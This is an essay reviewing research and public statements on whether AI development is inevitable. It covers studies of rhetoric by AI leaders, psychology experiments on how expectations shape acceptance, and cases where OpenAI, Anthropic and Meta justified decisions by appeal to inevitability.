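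Claims of an AI race can also be accurate. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, so American officials did not invent the rivalry. If the other side is racing, a lab or government that assumes otherwise may end up with the zero in the two-lab game. The missile gap claim did damage because it was false and, for a while, hard to check. Better information about what rivals are doing would help whether or not the race is real.

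### Essays, manifestos and national plans

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two essays from the fall of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Barkett argues that both present artificial general intelligence as the next stage of history rather than as the result of decisions by particular firms and investors. Altman, for example, moves from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to an "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of competing research programs as "deep learning worked".

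Some of Barkett's examples are less deterministic than this suggests. Altman wrote that compute, energy "and human will" would pave the way to the new age. Amodei comes closest to the word "inevitable" when he writes about democracy and the rule of law, which he thinks humanity was heading toward "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett also infers from the similarities that the companies' position in the industry produces this way of writing, but two essays published within weeks of each other are little evidence for that, and one author may have influenced the other.

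In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded a larger sample, sentence by sentence: 14 texts that AI leaders published between 2017 and 2025. The leaders varied widely in how much faith they placed in technology. The enthusiasts most often combined promises of utopia with claims that progress was inevitable, and enthusiasm generally grew after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This timing suggests that the technology's success caused some of the rhetoric, though the rhetoric may also have influenced the technology.

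Neither Barkett nor Pérez-Urbina claims to know how readers reacted. But Barkett, drawing on sociologists who study expectations, describes one way the essays could matter. If people believe a technology is coming, they invest in it, train for it and treat it as legitimate, which makes it more likely to come.

Computer chips are the standard example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later changed to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps based on this trend, so that makers of lenses, chemicals and machinery knew what they had to have ready and when. Each company had a reason to keep to the schedule because it expected the others to, so Moore's prediction probably helped bring about the progress it described. Planning for the trend to continue could help companies coordinate,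 but it couldn't make the work physically easier, and the pace slowed in the 2010s as components approached the size of a few dozen atoms.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks for determinism in one text from each of three camps that disagree about AI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed up AI development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on the harm AI does to marginalized people now. The paper concludes that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

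But a warning that disaster will come unless governments stop it is a call to action as well as a forecast, because it implies that governments can prevent the disaster. Oldenburg and Papyshev also see determinism in government policy, for example in President Joe Biden's 2023 order, which used the amount of computing power in training to determine which models needed oversight. That rule is based on the assumption that larger models are more dangerous, which doesn't imply that anyone has to build them.

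Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers, but they cite an earlier study that bears on the ideas' effects. In it, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their visions differed along political, cultural and economic lines. This suggests that calling AI inevitable still leaves governments a good deal of room to choose.

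### Do people come to like what they expect?

Psychologists have tested the effects of expectations more directly, though mostly on topics other than AI. For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) gave 288 people in California a supposed expert forecast in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. The five versions ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. Republicans and Democrats tended to rate a candidate's victory as more desirable when they had read that it was more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. The trend was weakest among Democrats rating Bush and absent among people without a party.

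In a second experiment, Kay and his colleagues told 203 Stanford students that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing. When the change was large, students who thought it more likely also found it more desirable, whether fees were going up or down. Small changes had no such effect. If people respond to AI in the same way, those with the most at stake, such as workers who expect to lose their jobs, would be the most inclined to persuade themselves to accept it. Even so, the students still preferred lower fees to higher ones at every level of likelihood.

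A later study, *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), complicates this. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told some of their 76 undergraduates that the government would definitely lower city speed limits, and others that it would if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Students who thought the change was certain liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who thought it was only likely liked it less. The differences were largest among frequent drivers. In a second experiment, which asked 258 Americans about a ban on using phones while driving, even a small chance that officials would reject the ban produced a backlash.

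On this evidence, calling AI inevitable could weaken opposition to it, while calling it very likely could strengthen that opposition. A worker who hears that full automation is coming whatever anyone does might make peace with it. The same worker might get angry and write to Congress after hearing that it is coming unless Congress acts, as Bernie Sanders argues.

But the two sets of experiments don't clearly agree. In the tuition study, an 80% chance of a large increase made students more accepting, whereas a "very likely" phone ban made people less accepting. Perhaps people resist losing a freedom more than losing money. AI could involve both, so it is hard to say which reaction to expect. The 2012 study also used small groups, with about 25 students in each for the speed limits and 32 people in each for the phone ban, and some of the results only just reached statistical significance.

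This research draws partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to reduce conflicts between what they think and what they do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a test by 39 laboratories, with nearly 4,900 participants, that cast doubt on one of the main experimental methods in the field. Kay and Laurin used different methods, so the test doesn't refute their findings, but it is a reason to repeat their experiments on a larger scale.

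Attitudes outside the laboratory seem to shift most when a change takes effect. Kristin Laurin reports three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). In one, people in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force, although they had known it was coming. Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science that opinion polls taken before a policy starts will therefore overestimate the opposition to it. By the same reasoning, a company that wants people to accept AI agents may achieve more by deploying them than by calling them inevitable.

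There is little causal evidence about AI itself. No known experiment has compared what people support after being told that AI is inevitable with what others support after being told that it isn't. The closest is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an online experiment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. A short text can therefore change what people say about AI policy, at least right after they read it, but these messages were about AI's benefits, not whether AI is inevitable.

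Expecting fast AI development has not led most people to favor it. In a poll reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, around half of the respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible, and 64% wanted some form of immediate pause. The institute campaigns for such a pause, and different wording might have produced different numbers.

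### "Someone will build it"

The belief that AI is inevitable has also been a reason to start AI companies, including some that describe safety as their purpose. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December, and the email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, reasons similarly. Its constitution for Claude describes the company's strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

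Both companies assumed that AI would arrive but that its control was still undecided. The argument is sound if it is also true that AI would have arrived as soon without the new company, and that the company makes the outcome safer than it would otherwise be.

The history of ChatGPT counts against the claim about timing. Google had similar language models in 2022 but was cautious about releasing them. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot within about ten weeks. OpenAI's founders had wanted an alternative to Google, but the launch of ChatGPT also helped push Google to move faster.

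Anthropic can point to better evidence on safety. In 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. A small nonprofit without a leading model of its own would probably have influenced them less. It is much harder to say whether such policies have reduced the danger more than another competitor has increased it.

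Any company can use the claim that AI is inevitable to justify joining the race to build it. If five companies each join because they expect the other four to, their expectations all come true, even if each would have preferred no race. OpenAI tried to address this in its 2018 charter, which promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project with similar values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In an assurance game, where each player would hold back if confident that the others would too, this promise is sensible because it gives rivals less reason to hurry, but it left OpenAI to judge which projects qualified.

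A project can also continue after the fear that started it is gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to finish the experiment or shorten the war with Japan, and by then the project had enormous factories and momentum. People who enter a race because of a particular rival could decide in advance what they will do if that rival drops out.

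The belief that AI is inevitable can be sincere, but it is also convenient, because it lets people do interesting and well-paid work without feeling responsible for the result. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recognized this when he spoke about his regrets after leaving Google in 2023. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

### What if the claim is true?

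An inevitability claim can be discouraging and still be correct. Critics often treat the harm such claims might do as a reason to reject them, which is a mistake. If advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, campaigns to prevent it use up money and goodwill that could have gone into making it safer.

Suppose a campaign to prevent a dangerous technology has a 1% chance of success and would avoid 100 units of harm, while a campaign for a safer design has a 20% chance and would avoid 30. On average, the first would avoid 1 unit and the second 6, so anyone who thinks the technology is almost sure to come should work on its design. Many AI safety researchers do roughly this, and believing that AI is coming has given them a reason to act. But if the chance of prevention were 10%, the first campaign would avoid 10 units on average and be the better choice. Either exaggerating or denying inevitability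 may therefore steer effort away from the more valuable campaign.

The belief that AI will arrive discourages work on its design only if people extend it to mean that the design is inevitable too, as the Mechanize essay does.

### Decisions that people explained this way

Some of the clearest cases concern money, release dates and safety rules. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation and had made the case for tool AI five years earlier, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation said the grant's main benefit would be a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. OpenAI already had pledges of $1 billion from others, so it was going to do its research with or without the grant. The grant made sense on that assumption, but it also gave the lab the support of a funder known for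 worrying about AI's dangers.

Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, and explained that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. This looks like an assurance game, in which a lab holds back as long as its rivals do. But Anthropic changed course in response to a product that millions of people were already using, and a speech about inevitability is unlikely to have had the same effect.

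Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while its competitors pressed ahead. Yet in November Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for anyone else. The company gave up a standing promise because it did not expect its rivals to hold back, but it still slowed down when it saw a specific reason to.

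In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended publishing the weights of its models, which lets anyone run and modify them. Some people wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China couldn't get them. Zuckerberg replied that closing them would not work, because a model fits on a thumb drive and America's adversaries are good at espionage. He was arguing that losing control of the models was inevitable, so Meta might as well release them openly.

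He gave other reasons in the same letter, including that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A year later, in 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as its models approached superintelligence. Models had not become harder to steal in the meantime, so the inevitability of theft was probably never his main reason for openness.
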